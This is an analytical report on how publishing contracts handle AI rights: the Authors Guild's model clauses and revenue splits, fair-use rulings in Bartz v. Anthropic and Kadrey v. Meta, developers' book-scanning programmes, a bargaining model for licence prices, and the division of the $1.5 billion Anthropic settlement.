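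Two other model clauses limit how publishers use AI. One bars the publisher from uploading the manuscript or the author's personal information to consumer chatbots without written permission. If the author agrees, the publisher must ensure that the chatbot's developer does not train on the material. The other prohibits substantive editing with AI but allows basic spelling and grammar checks. The uploading clause followed an April statement by the Authors Guild (2026) about reports that some publishing staff were already uploading such material. In October, The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarised a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously that large publishers had forced AI tools into the editorial process, resulting in invented quotations.

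Some publishers have written their own exceptions. According to the blog Ebooks Depository, the Guild's policy director, Umair Kazi, has seen standard clauses that permit AI use "in their regular practice" without defining that practice. If the publisher later uses AI for developmental editing, it can say that this has become its regular practice.

### Choosing which uses to license

An author who wants the publisher to sell some AI rights can add the Guild's list to the contract. The publisher gets no right that the list omits or the author crosses out. The Guild suggests these splits:

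| Use | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Retrieval | 50% | 50% |
| AI summary of the book | 50% | 50% |
| Enhancing or chatting with the book | 50% | 50% |
| Chatting with a character | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Generating fan fiction | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| Chatting with several of the author's books | 80–90% | 10–20% |

The Guild proposes an even split where the use resembles the permissions publishers already sell, and a much larger share for the author where the publisher acts more like a licensing agent. Optional wording makes the publisher's AI rights non-exclusive, so the author can also license the book elsewhere.

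The list treats retrieval and chatting with a book as separate categories, but the Guild's explanation of retrieval gives "chat with this book" as an example. Bernoff's *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts* also describes retrieval as a way to build a system on a single book's content. An author who crosses out the chat line but keeps retrieval may therefore still have allowed a chatbot. The retrieval line also lacks the limit to personal, non-commercial use that the Guild attaches to summaries and chat. An author who only wants researchers' tools to look up and cite the book would have to add that restriction.

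### Consent to each deal

If the author leaves a right on the list, the publisher can license it to any buyer. Another option requires the publisher to get the author's written consent before each licence and to give at least fifteen business days' notice of the terms, which is three weeks, compared with the few days that Black Inc. allowed. Requiring written consent also prevents the publisher from treating silence as agreement, which Johns Hopkins did.

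Under the model wording, the author must not delay unreasonably. This limits how long the author can take to decide but not the reasons for refusing, so an author can turn down every AI developer on principle. Publishers often ask authors to agree not to unreasonably "withhold or delay" consent. Adding "withhold" would change the bargain considerably, because an author might then have to defend a refusal based only on dislike of AI.

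The notice must cover the terms of the licence, but the clause does not specifically require the publisher to name the buyer. Secrecy about the buyer troubled many HarperCollins authors more than the price did, so authors would do well to add that requirement. The Guild offers a weaker alternative for publishers that find it impractical to ask about every deal. Under it, they need the author's approval only for exclusive licences. That would be a small concession for the publisher, but it would not have covered the HarperCollins deal, which was non-exclusive.

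### Payment outside the advance

The Guild warns that AI income will typically count against the advance unless the contract says otherwise. Its optional payment clause requires the publisher to pay the author's share within thirty days of receiving the money. Under this clause, the publisher cannot use that share to recover the advance or deduct from it what the author owes on other earnings. The author would also get the money months sooner than through ordinary royalty statements.

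The Guild accepts one alternative, in which the publisher includes AI rights in the main deal and pays a larger advance for them. This gives the author money even if no developer buys a licence. But an author without a competing offer may struggle to tell whether the advance went up.

The clause specifies when the author is paid but not how the publisher calculates the amount. If the publisher first deducts $1,000 in costs from a $5,000 fee, an author with an 80 per cent share gets $3,200 instead of $4,000.

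A lawsuit against the textbook publisher McGraw Hill shows how the calculation of receipts can affect authors' royalties. McGraw Hill sold e-textbooks through an online platform and paid royalties on the whole price until it began attributing part of the price to the platform and paying no royalties on that part. The Second Circuit revived the authors' breach of contract claim in 2024. Authors Alliance's *Revived Class Action Against McGraw Hill* (2024) applies the case to AI licences, recommending that authors check how their contracts define receipts and use any right they have to audit the publisher. An AI product that combines a book with software would raise the same question of how much of the price to attribute to the book.

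### How much the publisher should keep

The Authors Guild has raised the share of training-licence fees it recommends for authors. In December 2024 it considered 75 to 85 per cent fair in most deals, depending on the publisher's role. In November 2025 it recommended 75 or 80 per cent for a training-only licence, and in 2026 it recommended 80 to 90 per cent. On HarperCollins's $5,000 fee, the author would receive $3,750–$4,250 under the 2024 proposal and $4,000–$4,500 under the 2026 one. Over the same period the Guild began to recommend an even split for retrieval, so it now concedes much more to publishers on the kind of licence that Wiley has been moving towards.

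The table compares three splits of the $5,000 fee. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the publisher spends $300 a title on contacting the author, checking the contract and preparing the file.

| Author's share | Author | Publisher | Publisher after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,200 |
| 80% | $4,000 | $1,000 | $700 |
| 90% | $4,500 | $500 | $200 |

The publisher covers its costs in all three cases, but it might not on a cheaper licence. If the Taylor & Francis deals brought in about $375 a title, a 10 per cent share would give the publisher $37.50, less than the $40 it might cost just to find and write to each author.

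Publishers base their case for a larger share on more than costs. A publisher can claim that it created much of the value by assembling the collection, since a single title is worth very little to a developer. It also usually has to promise the developer that it holds the rights, and it is liable if it does not. It paid to edit the book, and it may lose sales if a model's output competes with it. Many contracts also already provide an even split for reprints and quotations.

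The Guild compares training with translation rights instead, for which authors customarily keep 75 or 80 per cent. It argues that a developer pays for the author's expression, and that the publisher should receive an agent's fee plus compensation for any extra work. The Australian Society of Authors adds that authors and illustrators bear more of the risk because AI is likely to displace their work. Publishers may lose sales too, but they can spread the loss over a whole list, while most authors depend on a few books.

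The Guild's principle is more useful than its percentages. With a 15 per cent agent's fee and the assumed $300 in costs, the publisher would keep $1,050 of the $5,000, leaving the author 79 per cent. On a $375 fee with $40 in costs, it would keep about $96, leaving the author 74 per cent. The principle covers the publisher's costs at either price. It requires the publisher to show what it spent, but an author would have little reason to check the figures when only a few dollars are at stake. The strongest objection is that it pays the publisher nothing for assembling the collection, so it suits a publisher that relays a single offer better than one that spent years building a specialist list.

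### Whether "other electronic rights" already covers training

A publisher that claims training rights under an existing trade contract usually relies on a general phrase among the subsidiary rights, such as "other electronic rights" or "other digital rights". If the phrase covers training, the publisher needs no new clause and the contract's existing split applies. The author's share is often 50 per cent, and it counts against the advance. An author can therefore ask for the Guild's terms only if the phrase does not cover training.

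The Guild objects that training produces nothing for people to read, and says it knows of no contract that lists AI training as a subsidiary right. The words around "other electronic rights" can also support its reading. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the items before it, so after e-books and databases the phrase would mean other ways of delivering the text to readers. Stein read "Xerox and other forms of copying" this way, as covering only photocopying.

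Publishers can point to Buchwald, who refused to narrow the words "other electronic means" in George's contract. They can also argue that AI training licences resemble licences they already sell. Academic publishers have for years let companies run software over their articles to extract data, which, like training, doesn't produce anything to read. This argument suits scientific publishers better than publishers of novels, who would struggle to show that anyone in the trade had such licences in mind.

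Authors Alliance's *What happens when your publisher licenses your work for AI training?* (2024) concludes that in many cases publishers can license training without asking the author, especially where the author has transferred the copyright. This conclusion carries some weight because the organisation represents authors, not publishers. It adds that the result under more limited contracts will depend on their wording. Eve (2024), an academic with a Routledge contract, thinks Routledge's standard terms already allow training. In that contract, the author keeps the copyright and lets the publisher "distribute the Work in any format at any time". Sending Microsoft a file is arguably distribution, but Microsoft also has to copy the text to train on it, and a non-exclusive licence to distribute a book does not obviously let the publisher authorise that copying.

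A publisher also has to be able to find the contract that gives it the rights. When Cambridge, Oxford University Press and Sage sued Georgia State University over digital copies for students, the court dropped 16 of their 74 claims because the publishers could not document their rights. Authors Alliance takes this as a reason to doubt that publishers hold all the rights they sell in very large AI deals.

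The large trade publishers have mostly avoided testing the phrase. The publishing analyst Jane Friedman notes that they have so far acted as if they agree that training rights belong to authors. Regina Brooks, president of the agents' association, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that rights "belong to the author or the creator" unless the author has specifically granted them. That seems the better reading for trade books without a broad electronic clause, but it often is not for academic contracts.

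### Google's interactive e-books

The partnership that Google announced in August 2026 covers uses that the Guild lists separately. Expert Intelligence works inside Gemini Notebook, where it answers readers' questions with citations to the e-book and can turn the book into quizzes and audio summaries. It launched with more than 100,000 English-language books. According to Google, if a reader shares a notebook, the other users have to buy their own copies to use the book in it.

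Google's Expert Intelligence uses retrieval, so its answers come from the purchased book and not from training data (Militot, 2026, *La nueva herramienta de IA de Google consigue el beneplácito*). Penguin Random House's chief executive, Nihar Malaviya, praised the requirement to buy the book first, and the Guild's chief executive welcomed the service. A training licence would not have given them this reason to approve, because a model trained on a book can answer questions from people who never bought it. An author might reasonably agree to Expert Intelligence and refuse training, but a clause that grants "AI rights" as a single item would prevent that.

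Payment also differs between the two uses. In its announcement, Google mentions no payment beyond the price of the e-book. If there is none, the author gets the usual $2.10 or so from a $12 e-book, and there is no extra income to divide under the Guild's even split for chatting with a book. The author then gains only if the feature sells more copies. If Google did pay the publisher an extra dollar a copy, the author would get 50 cents under the Guild's split, or 25 cents if the publisher treated it as ordinary e-book income. In *News Summary*, an article for the Alliance of Independent Authors, Holloway writes that it remains to be seen how much the service will benefit rightsholders.

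Readers can combine several books in one notebook, which the Guild's list does not handle well. The Guild suggests an author's share of 50 per cent for chatting with one book and 80 to 90 per cent for chatting with several by the same author. Adding a second book by that author would change the rate, and Google would have to report this for the publisher to pay correctly. A flat rate for all reader-facing uses would be easier to administer.

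In a separate dispute, Hachette, the academic publisher Elsevier, the textbook publisher Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in July 2026 over the training of its Gemini models (Katz, 2026, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*). They allege that Google trained on works that publishers had supplied for Google Books, Google Play and its academic search engine (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. If the claims are true, publishers who let Google sell or display a book also gave it the file it needed for training. A licence for an interactive e-book should therefore expressly forbid training and limit how long the company can keep the file.

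Retailers may also add AI features without asking for a new licence. *Book insights in Google Play Books is now available* (Dikker, 2026) describes another Gemini feature that answers readers' questions, which Google offers on more than a million e-books. Amazon has a similar feature called "Ask this Book", and Publishers Weekly reports that such tools have raised questions about their legality. An author's contract cannot directly stop a retailer from adding these features, but it can require the publisher to refuse them where the publisher's agreement with the retailer allows. The model clauses do not include that requirement.

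### What publishers have agreed to

By May 2024, three of the five largest US trade publishers had contract wording that barred them from licensing a book for AI training, or training on it themselves, without the author's express permission. Hershberger (2024), in *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts*, identified them as Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan. In many cases the publisher added the wording only if the author or agent asked.

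This is the best evidence that authors have won a reservation in practice, but it does not show how many have. An author with an experienced agent probably has one, while a first-time author without an agent may not know to ask. These publishers gave up little by making the promise, since they were not selling training licences at the time. The promise is weaker than the Guild's clause because it covers only training and would not stop the publisher from licensing an interactive e-book.

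In 2024, Penguin Random House added a notice to its copyright pages forbidding the use of its books for AI training. The Verge (2024) compared the notice to the file that websites use to ask automated software not to copy their pages, and pointed out that a notice cannot take away a developer's fair use defence. The notice is addressed to outsiders and gives the author no rights against Penguin Random House.

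Smaller publishers vary more. *Why These Contract Clauses Are Scary* (2025), from the Writer Beware blog, criticised a contract in which a publisher claimed every existing right for ten years. An author who signed it without reserving AI rights would have little chance of arguing that it excluded training. In Publishers Weekly, Ken Brooks advised publishers to cover AI uses in all new contracts. Both sides now want contracts to address AI, but a publisher following that advice would be asking for the rights that the Guild tells authors to keep.

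### British principles and German law

In Britain, the Society of Authors says AI licensing should require "explicit, specific consent", as quoted in The Bookseller. An old electronic rights clause or an unanswered email would not be explicit consent. "Specific" could mean consent to AI training as a type of use, or consent to each deal. The Guild's list satisfies the first meaning, but only its optional consent clause satisfies the second. The Society's phrase doesn't set a revenue split or deadline, so authors who rely on it still have to negotiate both.

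German authors get some of this protection from statute. Until 2008, an author in Germany could not validly grant rights for types of use that were still unknown. Section 31a of the Copyright Act now allows such grants if they are in writing, but the author can revoke them. The publisher must notify the author before beginning the new use, and the right to revoke ends three months after the publisher sends the notice to the author's last known address. Section 32c entitles the author to separate, fair remuneration once the new use begins. Authors cannot waive either protection in advance.

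A scholar in Germany who gave a publisher all rights in 2012, including those for unknown uses, would be in a better position than a US scholar who assigned the copyright that year. If AI training counts as a new type of use, the German publisher has to give notice, wait three months and pay. The US scholar may get none of these protections. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that two US proposals on AI training, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, address copyright owners, although many working authors have transferred their copyright to publishers.

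The German rules still give authors less control than the Guild's clauses would. An author who does not reply within three months loses the right to revoke, whereas silence counts as refusal under the Guild's consent clause. The right to revoke also ends when the author dies, so heirs cannot use it. The statute does not fix a percentage, and an author who thinks the payment unfair may have to go to court. But authors are owed payment whether or not they answered the letter, which Taylor & Francis's authors could not count on.

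A transitional rule in German law covers contracts made between 1966 and 2007. If the author granted all the essential rights, exclusively and without limits of time or territory, the law treats the rights for uses unknown when the contract was signed as granted too, unless the author objects in time. The author is entitled to fair remuneration for those uses, but only a collecting society can claim it.

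Much depends on whether AI training is a separate type of use and when it became known. German courts treat a use as separate if it is technically and economically distinct. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice held that DVDs were not a new type of use compared with videocassettes, since they gave viewers the same film in a better format. Training is much further from publishing a book than a DVD is from a cassette, so the case for treating it as new is strong. But training was hardly unknown by 2024, so sections 31a and 32c would not help an author who signed a contract that year. A different rule would apply, under which a grant that does not name the use extends only as far as the contract's purpose requires, and publishing a novel does not require AI training.

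German law has an exception that lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. How far it covers generative AI is disputed. Where it applies, the developer needs no licence, so there is no fee for the author to share. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. A clause in the author's contract does not meet that requirement, so the author has to rely on the publisher to make the reservation.

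## Buying and scanning books instead of licensing them

Even when a contract keeps AI rights with the author, a developer can buy a copy of the book, scan it and train a model on the scan. The cost and legal risk of doing this limit what the developer will pay for a licence.

### Anthropic's Project Panama

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first got its books from pirate sites. Its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of nearly 197,000 books in early 2021 and at least five million copies from LibGen that June. The company took at least two million more copies from another pirate library in 2022. These facts come from *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by William Alsup, a judge on the federal trial court for northern California. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024.

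By then Anthropic had become wary of pirated books for legal reasons, although it kept the ones it had. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought that if Turvey had continued them, he might have reached agreements, as another technology company soon did with a major publisher.

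Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with searchable text, and Anthropic compiled its own catalogue of the collection.

Anthropic called this work Project Panama, according to papers that a court unsealed in January 2026. Folta, in *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions*, quotes an internal plan: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Slashdot's *How Anthropic Built Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars and bought books in batches of tens of thousands from sellers such as Better World Books. A contractor's document gave the target as 500,000 to two million books.

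If Anthropic spent $40 million on one to two million books, each cost roughly $20 to $40 to buy and scan. Licensing even 500,000 books at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title would have cost $2.5 billion. The authors received nothing from the second-hand copies, since royalties are due only on the first sale.

### What Alsup decided

On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on training, on scanning the books Anthropic had bought, and on keeping the ones it had pirated.

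Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used the books for a purpose very different from their authors'. In his view, a model that learns from books to write new text resembles a reader who learns to write, and authors cannot charge readers each time they draw on what they have read. The three writers did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup said that such a claim would make a different case.

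Scanning the printed books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned each copy, the scan replaced the paper, and nobody outside the company received the file. Alsup relied partly on the *Texaco* photocopying case, in which the trial judge, Pierre Leval, had suggested that copying journals onto microfilm to save space might be acceptable. Alsup assumed that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies if it had not been allowed to scan, but he held that copyright gives them no right to charge different prices for different formats.

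This reasoning favours print over e-books. Retailers usually sell e-books under terms that restrict copying, and breaking an e-book's encryption can itself be illegal, while the buyer of a printed book agrees to no such terms.

Alsup ruled that the pirated copies were not fair use. Anthropic kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided never to train on again, and each one displaced a copy Anthropic could have bought. Buying a copy later would not cancel its liability. Alsup ordered a trial on these copies, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed any of the three rulings.

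Other judges are free to disagree with Alsup, and a developer in different circumstances can't be sure of the same result. His approval of scanning depended on the printed copy being destroyed. He also declined to approve copies that Anthropic's engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training.

### Apple and Meta

The novelist Grady Hendrix and three other writers are suing Apple over the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. In an amended complaint, they allege that Apple began a scanning programme called Project Borders in 2025, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* reports their central allegation, that Apple expanded the programme after finding it cheaper to buy and digitise books than to license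 e-books from publishers.

The writers also allege that Apple kept the scans in central repositories. They quote an Apple engineer as saying the company was collecting all the printed information in the world, according to *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. Apple wants the number of scans kept secret, and the court has agreed to seal some details. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much cheaper scanning was or what price Apple compared it with.

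No court has tested these allegations. In its March 2026 answer to an earlier version of the complaint, Apple (2026) defended its training as fair use. It admitted that some of the data behind its models contained books or parts of books, and that it had licensed data from publishers. If the allegation about cost is true, Apple compared the two options and therefore bought fewer licences.

The evidence about Meta, the owner of Facebook, is firmer because the company has confirmed its programme, Project Vellum. In sworn answers, it named the executives who decided to buy and scan printed books, and said that Susan Li, its finance chief, approved the spending. *Meta's verified answers name the executives* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a website that follows AI copyright cases, notes that Meta did not reveal how many books it bought or what happened to the paper copies. If Meta kept them,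 it could not rely on Alsup's point that the scan simply replaced the book.

Authors suing Meta say that an internal slide deck labelled pirated collections "Unsafe" and cited the *Bartz* ruling as the reason for Project Vellum (Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026)). On that account, Alsup's order led Meta to replace pirated copies with scans of second-hand books rather than with licences from publishers. Scanning still carries legal risk. The authors' suits, filed in October 2026, allege that Meta used the scans to train its Muse Spark model (PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026)). As of that month, no court had ruled on whether Meta's scanning was lawful.

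### Whether a lost licence fee counts

A judge deciding fair use considers four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the fourth factor, authors argue that a developer who trains on their work without a licence deprives them of a licensing fee.

Alsup rejected the authors' argument, holding that copyright does not entitle them to a market for licensing their books for AI training. Anthropic had told him that negotiating with rightsholders would cost more than the licences were worth. He found that the evidence could support either side and assumed, in the authors' favour, that such a market could develop.

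Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reached the same conclusion. Thirteen writers, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued over Meta's Llama models. As Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains, Chhabria considered the claim to lost fees circular. A developer owes a fee only if the use isn't fair, so counting the unpaid fee as harm assumes that the use isn't fair. The same argument would work against anyone who relies on fair use, including a parodist, because the original author could always say that the parodist should have paid for a licence.

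The Second Circuit answered this charge of circularity in *Texaco* in 1994. It counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", which excludes a fee that an author has merely thought of charging. It also reasoned that counting lost fees is circular only if the chance of payment settles the case by itself, and not if they are one piece of evidence among several. If licences for a particular use are already sold, a user can hardly claim that getting permission is impossible.

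The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It concluded that the fourth factor weighs against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs. Where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. The report does not bind judges, and Alsup and Chhabria ruled the other way within weeks. In February 2025, however, Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Alsup distinguished that case because it concerned a legal search tool that competed with the plaintiff's own and did not generate text.

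The reply works well against the claim that counting fees is always circular. It is less convincing on how much weight the fees deserve, since developers may be buying licences only because they fear losing in court, as Microsoft argues in the OpenAI litigation. But disregarding the market has a circular effect too. Once judges say that training fees don't count, developers have less reason to pay them, and the lack of a market then seems to support the judges' view.

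In the OpenAI cases, Stein has to follow *Texaco*, so the Authors Guild's list of more than 120 licences has a better chance in New York than in California. He also has to follow *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision that copyright owners cannot claim lost fees for transformative uses. His ruling on fees may therefore depend on whether he agrees with the California judges that training is transformative.

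Chhabria offered authors a different argument about the market. A model trained on books can produce endless competing books, which could reduce sales of the originals without copying any of them. He expected this to hurt ordinary romance and spy novels more than the work of famous writers. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competition, but Chhabria found that comparison unconvincing. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm; the lawyer Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) quotes the order. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes his statement that, with better evidence, plaintiffs in cases like this "will often win".

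Later plaintiffs have taken up the argument. Textbook authors who sued OpenAI in August 2026 contend that schools may stop assigning textbooks if models can keep absorbing new editions (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement*). Lost textbook sales are easier to prove than lost sales of novels, because schools order textbooks in bulk and a lost order leaves a record. Chhabria will get another chance to apply his theory, because he is handling several later suits against Meta (Van der Sar, *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset, Deleted It*).

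### A bargaining model

The legal arguments affect the price of a licence through the developer's estimate of its risk. Suppose a developer wants a particular book and can scan it if it gets no licence. The most it will pay for a licence, *M*, is the sum of four amounts:

*M* = *C* + *R* + *Q* + *P*

*C* is the cost of buying and scanning the book. *R* is the legal risk that a licence removes. *Q* is the value of a clean file from the publisher, which has no scanning errors and may include chapter headings and subject labels. *P* is the value of any permissions that scanning cannot provide, such as showing users quotations from the book.

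Let *C* be $30, about the middle of the estimates for Anthropic. Suppose the developer sees a 10 per cent chance that a court will find its scanning and training unlawful and award $5,000 for the book. The expected cost, *R*, is then $500. It could be much higher or lower, because US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If *Q* is $20 and *P* is $150, *M* is $700.

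The least the author will accept, *L*, is the loss they expect from licensing. It includes sales lost to a model that can quote the book, and any weakening of the author's position in a future lawsuit. It doesn't include losses that would happen anyway, such as those from competition with the trained model if the developer will scan the book whether or not the author agrees. Let *L* be $100.

Any price between $100 and $700 leaves both sides better off. If they split the gain equally, the price is halfway between the two:

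*F* = (*M* + *L*) / 2 = $400

The author and publisher would then divide the $400. The table shows how the price changes if the courts ultimately accept scanning and training as fair use, first for a licence with extra permissions and then for a licence that covers only training.

| | Fair use unsettled | Fair use, extra permissions | Fair use, training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | $30 | $30 | $30 |
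| Legal risk removed | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Better file | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Extra permissions | $150 | $150 | $0 |
| Most the developer will pay | $700 | $200 | $50 |
| Least the author will accept | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Price | $400 | $150 | No deal |

Without the legal risk, publishers and developers can still agree on a licence with extra permissions, but no price for training alone suits both. Wiley's move towards retrieval makes sense on this reasoning, because scanning doesn't give a developer updated articles or the right to display them.

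The equal split is an assumption. A developer negotiating over thousands of titles loses little if one negotiation fails, while the author of a book that has stopped selling may have no other offer. If the author gets a fifth of the gain, the price in the first column falls from $400 to $220.

HarperCollins's price of $5,000 is far above anything in the table. With the other figures unchanged, an equal split would produce that price only if the licence removed $9,700 of legal risk per book. It seems more likely that the buyer had other reasons to pay, such as wanting to set a public price, as Emily Oster suspected.

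The bargaining model also changes if courts require permission for training, because the developer can then no longer lawfully scan the book for training without a licence. The most it will pay for a licence depends on how much worse its AI model would be without the book.

### What books add to a model

Alsup found that Anthropic had come to see books as the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, cheaper than hiring staff to write examples or spending more on computing. It particularly wanted well-edited writing, because its customers wanted Claude to write well. A senior manager at Meta considered books "actually more important than web data", according to The Atlantic (2025). Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before talks with publishers stalled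 in spring 2023. Mark Zuckerberg then approved the use of unlicensed books.

Experimental results are more mixed. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained Norwegian models with and without different kinds of publishers' text. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models' scores on a range of tasks, while adding fiction seemed to lower them. The choice of tasks mattered, since tests of factual questions or translation barely measure how well a model writes dialogue. Anthropic valued "captivating" stories because people use its commercial product for writing.

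In *Kadrey*, Meta relied on an expert's finding that a single book changed a model's benchmark performance by less than 0.06 per cent, which the company called no different from noise. It therefore argued that none of the plaintiffs' books had any economic value as training data.

Books as a class can be valuable even if removing any one of them makes no measurable difference. Each test removes one book while all the others remain, and the others supply nearly everything the missing book would have taught. If Meta ran the test on 200,000 books one at a time and found nothing each time, adding up the results would make the entire library worthless, yet Meta considered paying $100 million. Alsup rejected a similar argument about the pirated copies. Anthropic had called the effect of one lost sale too small to count, and he replied that a judge must consider what would happen if everyone could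 do the same, which a developer negotiating with one author has no duty to do.

A single book matters more when users ask about it. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested leading models on 12,916 books by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking the model to supply it. The models did better on books in the pirated Books3 collection, and the difference was larger for less popular books. This is probably because the web has many quotations and summaries of bestsellers, while the full text may be the only good source for an obscure book. An obscure book can therefore be more valuable to a developer than its sales suggest, if enough users ask about it.

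### One refusal and many

In another invented example, courts have decided that training needs permission. A developer wants 500,000 books, which together would add $500 million to the value of its model, or $1,000 a book on average. It can choose from two million books that it considers equally useful. The value added is proportional to the square root of the number of books, so it falls slowly at first as the number drops. With 200,000 books, 40 per cent of what the developer wants, the model would still gain about $316 million in value, or 63 per cent of the full amount.

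| Authors who refuse | Books available | Developer's loss | Loss per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,999,999 | $0 | $0 |
| Half | 1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Three quarters | 500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Nine in ten | 200,000 | $184 million | $102 |
| All | 0 | $500 million | $250 |

An author who refuses alone costs the developer nothing, because the developer can use another book instead. The same is true until 1.5 million authors have refused. Each refusal after that costs the developer money, and if all the authors refuse, it loses an average of $250 per author. An author who expects most others to sign has little reason to hold out for more than *L*, even though the books are worth $500 million together. Authors can therefore gain from bargaining jointly, for example through a collective licence.

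Alsup's reasoning on necessity also weakens the authors' position in a negotiation, because he accepted that Anthropic could have trained Claude without their particular books. The authors had made this argument to show that Anthropic had no need to copy their work. But a model needs at least hundreds of thousands of books, even when most of its training text comes from elsewhere, so he thought using any one of them was about as reasonable as using another.

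Books are not all interchangeable, which helps some authors. A developer building a tool for doctors cannot replace a leading medical reference work with a book on another subject, and there may be only a few suitable alternatives. A publisher that owns most of the good books on a subject can hurt a developer by refusing to license them, even if no other publisher refuses. That strengthens the case for paying publishers such as Wiley something for assembling a collection. Most novels and general nonfiction have many more substitutes, at least for training.

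All of this assumes that developers need permission. If scanning and training remain lawful without it, a developer refused by every author could still buy the 500,000 books second-hand. In the earlier example, it would spend $30 a book on scanning and go without better files and extra permissions worth $170 a book. The refusal would therefore cost it $200 a book, or $100 million in total, a fifth of the cost if training needed permission. Most of that $100 million is the value of permissions the developer may not want.

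## The Anthropic settlement: dividing $1.5 billion between authors and publishers

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. No developer is known to have paid anything close to that for book licences. Authors and publishers had to divide the money, as they do with a licence, but a court approved and published the rules for dividing it.

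### Compensation for piracy

Unlike a training licence, which permits future copying, the settlement pays for past copying. Alsup had ruled that training was fair use, which left only the pirated copies for trial. The settlement does not license Anthropic to "torrent, scan, or train AI models" on any book, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

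Authors and publishers gave up more than their piracy claims. They can no longer sue Anthropic for downloading, scanning, keeping, training on or otherwise using a listed book up to late August 2025, even if a higher court later decides that training needs permission. They can still sue over Anthropic's later conduct and over anything its models produce. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and all copies of them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them.

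The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) described the money as payment for pirated books that Anthropic used to train Claude. Anthropic stated in the settlement that none of the pirated files were in the training data of any model it has released commercially, which, if accurate, means the $1.5 billion paid for very little training.

Publishers share in the money because the claims concern piracy. Most trade authors never granted their publishers training rights, so they could have argued that a payment for training was theirs alone. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* raises this argument and cites the reply of the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that the settlement concerns the right to reproduce the book, not training. A publisher with an exclusive licence usually holds that right. US law calls that publisher the right's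 legal owner and an author who receives royalties its beneficial owner. Alsup had included both in the class, the group on whose behalf the three writers sued.

### Which books qualified

Anthropic downloaded about seven million files, but the settlement covers only 482,460 books. About three million files were duplicates. Of the remaining four million or so works, around 2.5 million were not in English, and few of those had a US copyright registration. Many of the English works were also unregistered.

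A book qualified if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The timing matters because only owners who register in time can claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. Owners of other books can still sue, but they would have to prove their losses, which for a single pirated copy might be little more than the price of the book.

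Owners who did nothing gave up their claims, just as Johns Hopkins authors who did not respond gave up their chance to refuse. If either the author or the publisher opted out, the book was excluded from the settlement for both. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived in time, covering 1,802 books.

On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement and overruled every objection (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). She had taken over the case from Alsup, who has retired. She reasoned that authors and publishers would have received nothing if they had lost at trial, and that even a win could have led to years of appeals.

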